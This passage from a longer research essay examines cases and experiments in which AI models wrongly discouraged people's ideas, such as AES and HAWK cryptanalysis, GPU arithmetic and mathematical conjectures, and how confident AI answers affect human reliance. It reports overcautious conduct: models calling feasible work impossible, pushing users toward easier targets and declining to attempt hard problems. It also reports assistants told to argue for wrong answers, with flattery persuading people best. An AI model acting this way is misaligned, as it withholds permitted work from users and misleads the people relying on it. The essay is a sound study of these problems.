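In the recorded cases, people kept going after a model discouraged them and got results it had called impossible or unlikely, usually with a lot of extra computing or engineering. Part of what the models said was true, so their errors were often narrower than the stories suggest. These cases show that models can wrongly discourage people and what that sounds like, but not how often it happens.

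### A cipher with "nothing easy to find"

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two research projects with its model Claude Mythos Preview. In one, a researcher asked the model to improve on the best known attacks against weakened versions of AES, a widely used cipher. AES-128 encrypts a message by repeating the same operation for ten rounds. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's safety margin.

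Anthropic writes that the model would not engage at first, claiming that improvement was impossible. The messages the company quotes are a little milder. In one, the model said the search had "found nothing because there's nothing easy to find", since this was the most studied cipher of its type. In another, about the versions with five and six rounds, it told the researcher that "the target has to change" to get a different outcome.

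The researcher answered that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". Claude then rewrote the program that directed its agents, telling it to search for new ideas, and found some that would help with six rounds. The researcher next asked about seven rounds and sent three more messages of any substance:

1. After a few hours, Claude was still trying simple attacks. The researcher asked for new ones, of the kind a top researcher would look for.
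2. The next morning, Claude wanted to switch to a different cipher. The researcher refused.
3. That night, the researcher repeated that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit".

According to The Hacker News (2026), Claude found the central idea after about three days and refined it over the following days. The finished attack on seven rounds is 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous attack. The model's work cost roughly $100,000 in usage fees.

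None of these messages contained any cryptography, so the model evidently didn't need a technical hint. But other things changed besides the encouragement. Claude had rewritten the program that directed its agents, the target had moved from six rounds to seven, and the search went on for days. Anthropic describes no comparison run without the encouraging messages, so it is unclear how much they mattered.

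The model was right that there was nothing easy to find. The search produced a billion tokens of output, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. The model was wrong to conclude that the researcher should pick another target, though even that might have been good advice for someone with a few hundred dollars to spend. The attack also has little practical value, because an attacker would need the encrypted versions of about 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages, which is far out of reach. The Hacker News points out that Anthropic used tests of the attack's parts to estimate the total work required.

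### Two agents with opposite verdicts

The other project concerned HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Several agents running on Claude Mythos Preview worked on the project together. The person in charge was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly advised them on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

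Two of the agents considered what became the key idea. The first rejected it as infeasible, but the second found a way to use it, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that they had an effective attack. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and again cost roughly $100,000.

Here no human had to overrule the model, because a second agent was working on the same idea. Both agents ran on the same model, so someone who had asked only one agent might have received either the "infeasible" verdict or a different one, much like the developer who gets six "no"s and four "yes"es about the charting library. Anthropic doesn't give the first agent's reasons, so it could have made a mathematical error or stopped too early.

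This result was much easier to check than the one on AES. The attack runs from start to finish on a small version of HAWK, with an expected time of three hours and 42 minutes on a large server, and a test signature confirms that the recovered key works. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew their candidate the day after Anthropic published the result, because the obvious repairs would have made HAWK uncompetitive.

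The idea that the agent rejected as "infeasible" was a promising step in a direction that specialists were already exploring. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), the HAWK designer Leo Ducas recalls three or four earlier attacks that came very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, believes that only one modest step was missing. A human reached similar results later the same week. The case is therefore weak evidence about how models treat truly unusual ideas.

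### Scoring a forecast against its baseline

Neither Anthropic project produced a numerical forecast from the model that could be checked against the outcome. Silva reports several such forecasts in *When LLMs Told Me It Would Not Work*. He wanted to use graphics processors (GPUs) to solve large systems of equations in exact whole numbers, as some cryptographic methods require. He aimed for a speedup of more than 100 times.

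The numbers grow during the calculation, sometimes beyond 10,000 bits. GPUs are fast when they perform the same small operation many times at once, but they handle such long numbers badly. Silva proposed avoiding long numbers for most of the work by replacing each one with its remainders after division by several primes. For example, 23 leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7, and no other whole number from 0 to 104 leaves the same three. With hundreds of primes, the GPU can work on each set of small remainders separately and reassemble the long numbers at the end.

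Silva discussed the plan with four models in November and December 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 discouraged him. Grok 4.1 did not, but he found its long, agreeable answers so empty that he stopped using it. His published dialogue merges the other three into a single speaker, and he describes it as a "heavily edited" version of weeks of conversation, so readers can't tell which model made which forecast or check the original wording.

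The models objected that earlier attempts had sped up long-number arithmetic on GPUs by a factor of only 2 to 5, that reassembling the numbers would use up the time saved, and that existing libraries for ordinary processors (CPUs) had been refined for 15 years. They first estimated a speedup of 5 to 10 times at best, then raised this to 20–60 times after Silva explained the design in detail. He then built the system, using Claude for prototypes and benchmarks.

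| Speedup | Models' forecast | Silva's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole calculation, over a sequential CPU | 20–60× | over 1,000× | 1,566× |
| Reassembling the numbers, over a CPU | 5–15× | 20–30× | 27–32× |
| Over leading CPU libraries | "competitive with but not dramatically better" | none | 1.2–2.8× over IML |
| Target application | none separately | none separately | 59× |

The models made a serious error in the first row, which is for a system of 256 equations. The result was 26 times the top of their range, and Silva's own forecast was much better. The models also underestimated the reassembly step by a factor of about two or more. But they were roughly right in the third row. IML is one of the established libraries they had told Silva he would need to beat, and 1.2 times faster is surely "competitive". The application is part of the preparation for zero-knowledge proofs,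 which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Its 59-fold speedup is just inside the range the models gave for the whole system, but short of the hundredfold gain Silva had set out to achieve.

Whether the models were wrong thus depends on the baseline:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{\text{running time of the baseline}}{\text{running time of the new program}}$$

If the new program takes one second, its speedup is 1,566 over a simple sequential program that takes 1,566 seconds, but only 2 over a well-tuned library that takes two seconds. Someone choosing which software to install mostly cares about the speedup over the library. The models' early output had included the point that Silva would have to beat the optimized libraries, "not just a naive sequential baseline".

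Silva's 1.2–2.8× figure against IML comes from Hensel lifting, which he added for larger problems. The models had named this technique as the reason IML would be hard to beat. The figure doesn't prove that his original remainder method would beat IML.

Silva says he asked "Is this possible?" and the models answered "Has this been done?" That fits their first reply, which relied on failed attempts to speed up long-number arithmetic, the thing he planned to avoid. It fits the later replies less well, because by then the models were discussing his actual design and their estimates were still far too low. They also said they weren't calling the plan impossible, and suggested a small prototype to check their estimates before he built the rest. Silva presents this as an attempt to steer him toward something safer, but it was sensible advice, since a fast prototype would have exposed their error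 within days or weeks. The models later admitted they had been wrong, but this adds little, because they were explaining figures Silva had just given them.

Silva also mentions an exchange in which he asked about replacing language models with a combination of neural networks and theorem provers for tasks such as coding. The first reply included the words "Don't try". This is blunter than any discouragement in the GPU dialogue, but Silva reports no result for the idea, so the advice cannot yet be counted as wrong.

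### Telling the model not to call a problem open

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had failed to solve for about fifty years. OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* contains the complete instructions. OpenAI told the model to assume that a proof exists and not to "answer that it is open". It also told the model not to give partial results or explain why the problem is difficult, and asked it to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up.

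No discouraging answer from a model was recorded in this case. The prompt shows only what its writers expected the model to do without such instructions, which is weaker evidence. Their expectation was common. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, many mathematicians have seen models try to avoid finding a new proof by citing humans' failed attempts. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told the magazine that most of the prompt is there to make the model put in the necessary effort. He thinks people make a similar mistake. Once a problem has a reputation for being hard, experts and students may spend less time on it, so an easy solution can go unnoticed.

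No one can say which instruction made the difference. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that the run took just under an hour, so the model did not obey the eight-hour minimum. Besides forbidding excuses, the prompt allowed up to 64 agents, kept many of them unaware of the currently favoured approach so that they would explore others, and assigned some to look for errors in each candidate proof.

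Telling a model to assume that a proof exists is risky, because some conjectures are false. Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture in 2026, and according to a footnote in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), the prompt for that work included encouragement. Encouragement to keep going is useful whether or not a conjecture is true, but telling Claude to assume this one was true would have pointed it in the wrong direction.

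The same page describes a case in which the model's doubts were partly justified. An Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. The employee told it to try again and sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Over a day and a half, about 60 agents found a proof that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie where the hypothesis puts them, up from 41.6%. Claude had wrongly doubted that it could make meaningful progress, but it didn't prove the hypothesis in that attempt, even with encouragement.

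### Do models underrate themselves?

Goedecke (2026), in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, argues that models asked for a breakthrough give up early or don't start, because they became able to solve long-standing problems before they had learned that they could. He compares this with how older models handled tedious work. Early coding agents asked to review every file in a project would look at a few and stop. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, was given a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 1,023 moves and responded that writing them all out was impossible, though Goedecke says a language model can generate a thousand moves.

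Developers have mostly stopped models from refusing tedious work, and he expects the reluctance about research to fade too, as AI discoveries enter the training data and models come across reports of them while working on new problems. Until then, he recommends repeating the hard goal and refusing an easier substitute.

Goedecke's argument fits the AES case well, but other explanations are possible. He notes that a model that declines to write a thousand lines may be responding to a limit on its output. Encouragement may also make a model work longer without changing its estimate of its own ability. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician who worked with Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, found that telling the system "You can do this" seemed to help, but he told Quanta Magazine that nobody on his team knew why (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). Coding agents are far too optimistic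 about ordinary bug fixes, so if Goedecke is right, the pessimism is specific to tasks with a reputation for being hopeless.

The Riemann hypothesis was one of his examples of a problem that models won't even attempt. In Opper's *リーマン予想を解いてください* (2026), a log of six models asked to solve it, all six voted "No", and Grok 4.1 Fast added that no AI "has the capability to solve it". In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude, and independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof refutes Grok's claim about all AI if it was meant to include future systems. The six models may still have been right about their own abilities, because Alpöge used a later system and guided it toward the right approach.

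Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces a reply Claude gave in the same month. Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Mowshowitz writes that Claude's biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as a sign that a proof might already exist.

Events with a calibrated forecast of 0.05% happen once in 2,000 cases, so when one happens, it is reason to suspect that the forecast was too low, but not proof. A week before the announcement, human forecasters on the site Metaculus also expected the proof much later, around 2035. If that was their median date and the chance was the same every day, their forecast implied about 0.8% for any 40 days, sixteen times Claude's estimate and above the ceiling Claude had set. The comparison is rough because Claude was judging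 one particular level of effort and many Metaculus forecasts were out of date.

### What the stories leave out

People rarely write about sound discouragement, just as they rarely post about correct denials. A wrong "no" followed by a success makes a good story, especially for a company that sells the model. Let *e* be the true share of discouraging verdicts that are wrong, *r*<sub>w</sub> the chance that someone publishes a wrong one, and *r*<sub>s</sub> the chance that someone publishes a sound one. The share of published verdicts that are wrong is then:

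$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{published}) = \frac{e\, r_w}{e\, r_w + (1-e)\, r_s}$$

Suppose people publish one in ten wrong discouraging verdicts and one in 10,000 correct ones. If 2% of all discouraging verdicts are wrong, 95% of the published ones will be wrong. If 30% are wrong, 99.8% of the published ones will be. A developer should treat a "no" very differently in these two cases, but a reader who sees only the published stories could hardly tell them apart, even with many more stories. Wrong verdicts are also undercounted, because a person who follows bad advice and gives up never finds out that it was bad.

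Reports of successful research have the same gap. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten mathematical problems at less than $2,000 each, Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Without that number, nobody can work out how often a model succeeds when it is pushed to continue after it suggests stopping.

Gómez-Serrano's team did report its failures. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 of 67 problems, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) gives a similar count for 191 cryptography tasks. According to The Hacker News, five models broke 65–86% of the easier schemes, but only six to twelve of the full-strength schemes with no known practical attack. These figures measure how often the systems succeeded, not how often they were wrong when they advised against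 something.

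## What do confident answers do to the people who receive them?

Confident answers make people more likely to agree with a model and surer of their own conclusions, even when the model is wrong. Advice from a model that is usually right still makes people more accurate overall. But most of the experiments used quiz questions, so they give only indirect evidence about whether a confident "that won't work" makes someone drop an idea.

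### How people read a confident answer

Small changes in wording greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on 4% of the answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. Each figure is therefore rough, but people clearly relied more on answers that sounded more confident.

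Most answers come with no such phrase, and people tend to overrate those too. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o were right, using only the models' text. With ordinary explanations, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Their estimates also separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.60. The models' token probabilities for the same answers had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, so the text left out a good deal of available information about likely errors.

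Longer explanations raised people's confidence further but did not help them spot errors. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model that conveys its confidence more accurately. They kept only the answers whose wording matched the token probabilities, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. People's estimates of whether the answers were correct became better calibrated, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they didn't answer more questions correctly. They knew little about the subjects, so they had no better answers of their own when they doubted the model's.

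A model's certainty also affects how sure people are of their own decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment with about 200 people, who were about a quarter of a point more confident on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. Whether the advice was correct had less effect on their confidence.

### More accurate and more overconfident

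In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized experiment that separated the effect of a model's answer from the effect of its stated confidence. People answered yes-or-no reasoning questions and estimated their chance of being right. One group then saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, another saw the answer with the model's stated confidence, and a control group had a chance to revise without seeing either. At the start, people were overconfident by only about 4 percentage points.

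Both kinds of advice made people 5.6 to 7 points more accurate. But their confidence rose by more, so mean overconfidence increased by 4.2 points among those who saw only the answer and by 7.6 points among those who also saw the model's confidence. Adding the confidence figure did not significantly improve accuracy.

The effect was confined to people who had been unsure. Among people whose confidence had been below the median, overconfidence rose by 7.0 points with the answer alone and by 14.1 points with the confidence figure. People with above-median confidence changed little in either accuracy or overconfidence.

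The models that Sun and colleagues tested overestimated their own accuracy by at least 20 points on average, so these results don't show that displaying confidence is always harmful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested more informative confidence figures. Each of its 110 participants received advice from one of five simulated AIs. Four of the AIs were right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People advised by these four reached between 67% and 78% accuracy, and they did better when the AI's confidence was more informative. The fifth group also reached 78%, although its AI was right only 55% of the time, presumably because people could tell from its confidence when to ignore it. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, but the trend across the groups was strong.

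*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that AI advice raised accuracy and left people's calibration unchanged. This doesn't necessarily contradict Sun and colleagues, because the paper measured whether more confident people were more accurate, which is closer to AUROC than to overconfidence. That relationship can hold even if everyone becomes overconfident.

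In a mathematical model by Sun and colleagues, people gain from the advice if the reward depends only on giving the right answer. But if they also decide how much to invest based on the answer, the extra overconfidence can lead them to invest too much and end up worse off, even though they are right more often. By the same reasoning, someone too sure of a discouraging answer would invest too little.

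### When the advice is wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), from the École Normale Supérieure, Sapienza and Milano-Bicocca, ran five experiments with 3,132 people for *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Because following a model is sensible when it is usually right, they chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. All the questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animation. The model had probably seen few written descriptions of such details. Participants could always decline to answer.

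In one of the experiments, 812 people were split into a group that could ask for the model's answer and a group that could not. Half of each group gained $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one. The table shows the share of questions with each outcome, with wrong answers calculated as the remainder.

| Group | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
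| No AI, no payment | 17% | 28% | 55% | 30 |
| AI available, no payment | 1% | 10% | 89% | 76 |
| No AI, payment | 21% | 33% | 46% | 38 |
| AI available, payment | 2% | 17% | 81% | 74 |

With the AI available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know", and their confidence roughly doubled. They also gave fewer right answers, so the advice must have led some people to answer wrongly where they would otherwise have been right.

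Payment made people more careful, but they still lost money. On these figures, paid participants lost an average of 6.4 cents per question with AI advice and 1.3 cents without it. Declining every question would have cost them nothing. In a later experiment, the model's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, and the result was similar. Without payment, 35% of responses were "I don't know" in the group without AI, compared with 1% in the group with it.

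The fall in accuracy is specific to questions the model gets wrong. GPT-5.5 and other more capable models often answered most of these questions correctly. The experiments also did not vary how confident the advice sounded, so they measure the effect of having a ready answer. A hedged answer might have left more people willing to say "I don't know".

That willingness matters for untested ideas, because "I don't know whether it will work" is often the right state of mind. If a flat "no" about the charting library has the same effect as a wrong answer about a film, it could convince a developer who was unsure that the idea won't work.

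### Doubt on display

Hedging did help in an older experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using an AI search tool that was right on four of them. For some people, the tool replaced its opening "Yes" or "No" with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". Agreement with the tool fell from 80.9% to 74.8%, and people's accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but it seems like" had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

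Most of the gain came on questions the tool got wrong, where people were right 33% of the time with the plain answers and 48% with the first-person hedges. On questions the tool got right, people did no worse overall with the hedges. But people without the tool were right on 65% of the questions it got wrong, so hedging recovered only about half the lost accuracy.

The experiment's design favoured hedging, though. The tool was right only half the time, and people working without it were right 74% of the time, so almost anything that made participants rely on the tool less would have raised their accuracy. With a tool that is right nine times in ten, the same hedges could make people reject good advice.

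A newer study with a similar design found no such benefit. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or each word shaded red according to how low a probability the model had assigned it.

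| Display | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shading for each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

The shading raised agreement with the AI for both right and wrong answers. One possible reason is that most words in a fluent answer are probable, so even a wrong answer can look mostly safe. This was one significant result among about a dozen outcomes, so the finding needs to be replicated. The other two displays made people less sure of their own answers, but none of the differences in accuracy was significant.

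Scores for each step also led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people may have judged the answer from the scores instead of checking it elsewhere. If so, a detailed display of doubt can replace the checking it was supposed to encourage.

The two studies' results may differ because people had become more sceptical of AI. When the AI didn't hedge, people agreed with it 81% of the time in the older study and 67% in the newer one, which left less excess trust to remove. The newer study also showed a search panel next to each question, and its uncertainty scores came from a model that is often overconfident.

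A much larger experiment found that confidence labels have small effects on first impressions. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 5,151 American adults each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or blood-pressure medication. Half the answers were wrong. Depending on the group, the answer came with no indicator, a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent speech bubble, links to sources, or links with a sentence about the level of certainty in the sources.

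People could hardly tell the right answers from the wrong ones. On a five-point scale of accuracy, they rated the right answers 3.78 on average and the wrong ones 3.63, although one wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day. When a confidence indicator appeared, people rated answers marked high-confidence 3.77 and those marked low-confidence 3.62. The indicator therefore affected perceived accuracy about as much as whether the answer was right.

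Once the researchers told people whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, while correctness had a very large one. This is reassuring only when people find out whether an answer was correct, and a developer who accepts a "no" and moves on usually won't.

People who found out that an answer was wrong lost more trust when it had come with high confidence. Overall, trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and 0.41 after low-confidence ones. Chatbot developers therefore have some reason to avoid false confidence, but only for errors that users discover. The study used static screenshots and asked for opinions, so it can't show what people would have done with the advice.

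### Warnings about AI in general

A company can warn people about chatbots in general instead of marking individual answers. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 people to see either the standard line "AI can make mistakes" or a series of cards that described particular risks and gave an example of each. Everyone then read the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

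The cards lowered average trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about AI risks in general. But people who saw the cards were no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. They averaged 3.85 on that question, compared with 3.97 for the others, and the difference was not significant.

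Lower trust is useful only if people become more sceptical of wrong answers than of right ones, and the study didn't test this. It also had no group without a warning, so it can't show whether the warning "AI can make mistakes" has any effect. A general warning would give the developer equal reason to doubt every verdict about the charting library.

### Reasons and links

Models usually give reasons when they say "no", and these reasons make people more likely to agree, whether or not the answer is right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) showed this in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. The experiment used questions that most people get wrong, such as whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. The researchers varied whether the model's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links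 to sources, or both. The table shows how often people agreed with the model.

| Included with the answer | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Agreement was higher for wrong answers in the first row because the researchers had chosen questions whose wrong answers sound plausible. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, so they helped people judge answers better than explanations did, even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one.

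Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with answers 70% of the time when the explanations were inconsistent and 83% of the time when they were consistent. Only three questions had such contradictions, and the researchers hadn't added them deliberately, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

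Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When the model was wrong and gave no sources, 65% of people said they were likely to ask a follow-up question after an unexplained answer, but only 28% did after an explained one. A developer who gets three fluent reasons why the chart can't update a single point may be less likely to ask the question that would expose the mistake.

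### People learn to distrust bad advice only with feedback

People could learn to discount a model's advice if they noticed that it was often bad. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right, always wrong, or right half the time. The researchers used the fifth to test how much participants now relied on it.

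When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded people 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. So people could argue with the unhelpful assistant for several minutes without realizing that its advice was consistently wrong.

People relied heavily on AI assistants in the early conversations, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of errors. They relied on AI assistants more often than on human advisers (83% of the time compared with 65%). Conversations persuaded people much more than a one-line hint such as "The correct answer is: A", and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

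These assistants were instructed to defend a given answer, which ordinary chatbots are not. The models that discouraged Silva from his GPU project, for example, raised their estimates after he explained his design. The questions were also hard. A separate group of students had averaged 47% on them, no better than guessing, so many participants had little reason to keep their first answer.

### Does a confident "don't" make people drop an idea?

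None of these experiments measured whether people gave up an idea of their own. The closest evidence is that both Jones and colleagues and Marcoccia and colleagues found that people can be talked out of a right answer. The comparison is limited because a quiz answer takes seconds to change and an idea may have taken someone weeks to develop.

People who are unsure are probably most at risk. Someone with a good idea and serious doubts about it may give it up after a discouraging answer. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, people with above-median confidence hardly changed how confident they were. In the less confident half, confidence rose by about 16 points after people saw the model's answer, and by about 26 points if they also saw its stated confidence. These figures are the sums of the changes in accuracy and overconfidence. The effect on less confident people may be why the people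 in stories of successful defiance, like Silva, tend to have been convinced already.

A shift of that size could easily change a decision. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of saving ten days of work justified a one-day test. If the model answers with a confident "no" instead of stating that 20% chance, and the developer's estimate falls to 8%, the expected saving is only 0.8 days. That is less than the test would take, so the developer drops the idea.

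People also seem to investigate less when they have an answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, people without the AI tool did their own internet search for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for people with it. The comparison exaggerates the effect, since the tool supplied links that many people said they used. But links lead to what others have already tried, so a developer considering an untried approach has to produce the evidence themselves.

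There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect than in the quizzes. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people usually give other people's advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it. They may hold even more firmly to their own plans. Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers answering questions outside their expertise, whereas a programmer who knows the charting library can judge the reasons behind a "no". Running the ten-line script would also give the programmer the kind of feedback that helped in the study by Jones and colleagues. However, accepting a "don't" saves work, which could make it more tempting than accepting a quiz answer.

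People sometimes benefit from dropping an idea. Advice raised accuracy when the models were good, and a well-founded "no" saves people from spending time on an attempt that would fail. The harm comes from verdicts that are wrong or stated with much more confidence than the evidence supports.

A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could give programmers a set of unusual approaches, some known to work and some known to fail, and randomly vary whether an assistant responds to each one with a flat "no", expresses the same doubts with a probability and a suggested test, or says nothing. They would record who tries each approach and how much time people lose on the ones that fail. If 60% of programmers tried a workable approach without discouragement and 40% did after a flat "no", about 100 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

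## Why is wrong discouragement harder to correct than wrong encouragement?

Wrong encouragement tends to be corrected when someone tries the bad idea and it fails. Someone who drops a good idea usually never finds out that it would have worked, so wrong discouragement can last indefinitely. Wrong discouragement tends to be the worse error when a trial is easy, safe and conclusive, but wrong encouragement can do far more harm when a trial is long or dangerous.

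### The missing feedback

If a model wrongly tells the developer that the charting library can update a single data point, the ten-line script will fail within minutes. If it wrongly says the library can't, the developer will write code that redraws the whole chart. That code will work, so the developer will have no reason to suspect there was a better way.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this kind of problem the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove lid and then avoids cold ones too. People and organisations repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't, so they stop collecting information about options that started badly. Denrell and March show that this biases learners against new and risky options, even if they don't dislike risk or change.

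Suppose a programming technique works on 60% of projects, and every developer tries it once and keeps using it only if it worked. The 40% whose first try failed go on believing that it never works, while the others eventually learn the true rate. The average estimate across all developers is then 0.4 × 0% + 0.6 × 60% = 36%. Developers who start out too optimistic correct their mistake by continuing to use the technique, but those who start out too pessimistic stop using it and get no evidence that would correct them.

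In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell proves that people's bias against an option remains even if they choose it less often rather than avoid it completely. Most Bayesian learners, who update their beliefs by the rules of probability, also end up underestimating the option.

Computer scientists call a similar problem "apple tasting", a name from *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992). A learner sees apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is discarding a good one, but the learner only finds out which kind an apple was by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter, which gets no correction for blocking a genuine email if the user never checks the spam folder.

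One remedy is to taste a few of the apples that look bad. Suppose that a learner told the truth about every apple would make at most *M*<sub>+</sub> false acceptances and *M*<sub>−</sub> false rejections. Without that information, it can taste each apple it would otherwise discard with a small probability *q*. Over *T* apples, this adds at most about *qT* tastings of rotten ones. Each wrong belief about good apples lasts for about 1/*q* discarded apples before a tasting exposes it. The best choice of *q* balances the two costs:

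$$M_+ + qT + \frac{M_-}{q} \;\; \text{is smallest at} \;\; q = \sqrt{\frac{M_-}{T}}, \;\; \text{where it equals} \;\; M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}$$

Raman and colleagues credit this bound to *Apple tasting* (2000), the longer version of the work. If each kind of mistake is limited to 5 with full information, the total limit for 1,000 apples rises from 10 mistakes to 146 when the learner finds out only about the apples it tastes. The learner then tastes about 7% of the apples it expects to be bad. For 10,000 apples the limit is 452. The 5 false acceptances stay the same, and all the extra mistakes come from having to find out about rejected apples.

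The number of mistakes also depends on how rare good apples are. If only one kind is bad, the learner can taste everything and make at most one mistake. But if only one kind is good, mistakes can grow with the square root of the number of apples, even though a learner with full information would need to make only one. Good unusual ideas are probably rare too, so finding them takes many mistakes, even for someone who knows that feedback is one-sided.

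### Scoring verdicts that people obeyed

One-sided feedback also makes it hard for researchers to measure how often a model's discouraging verdicts are wrong. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this difficulty in bail decisions, where researchers can observe only whether released defendants return to court. Judges don't choose whom to release at random, so researchers can't simply assume that the detained defendants would have returned at the same rate.

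D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering this problem at a company that made small loans. When an AI system rejected loans that human loan officers had approved, its decisions were easy to check because those loans had repayment records. But if the officers had refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

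Suppose a model discourages 100 ideas, and people try 20 of them anyway. If 6 work, the model was wrong about 30% of the ideas people tried, but it could have been wrong about anywhere from 6% to 86% of all 100, because nobody tried the other 80. Suppose the model also encourages 100 other ideas, and people try 90, of which 40 work. Then between 40% and 50% of the encouraged ideas are good, a range of 10 percentage points instead of 80. The 30% error rate may also be too high for the untried discouraged ideas, because people are more likely to defy a model when they have good reason to think it is wrong.

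A company that trained its model on the results of users' projects would have the same blind spot, because it would see many failures of ideas the model had encouraged but few successes of ideas the model had discouraged.

### False warnings in a game about beans

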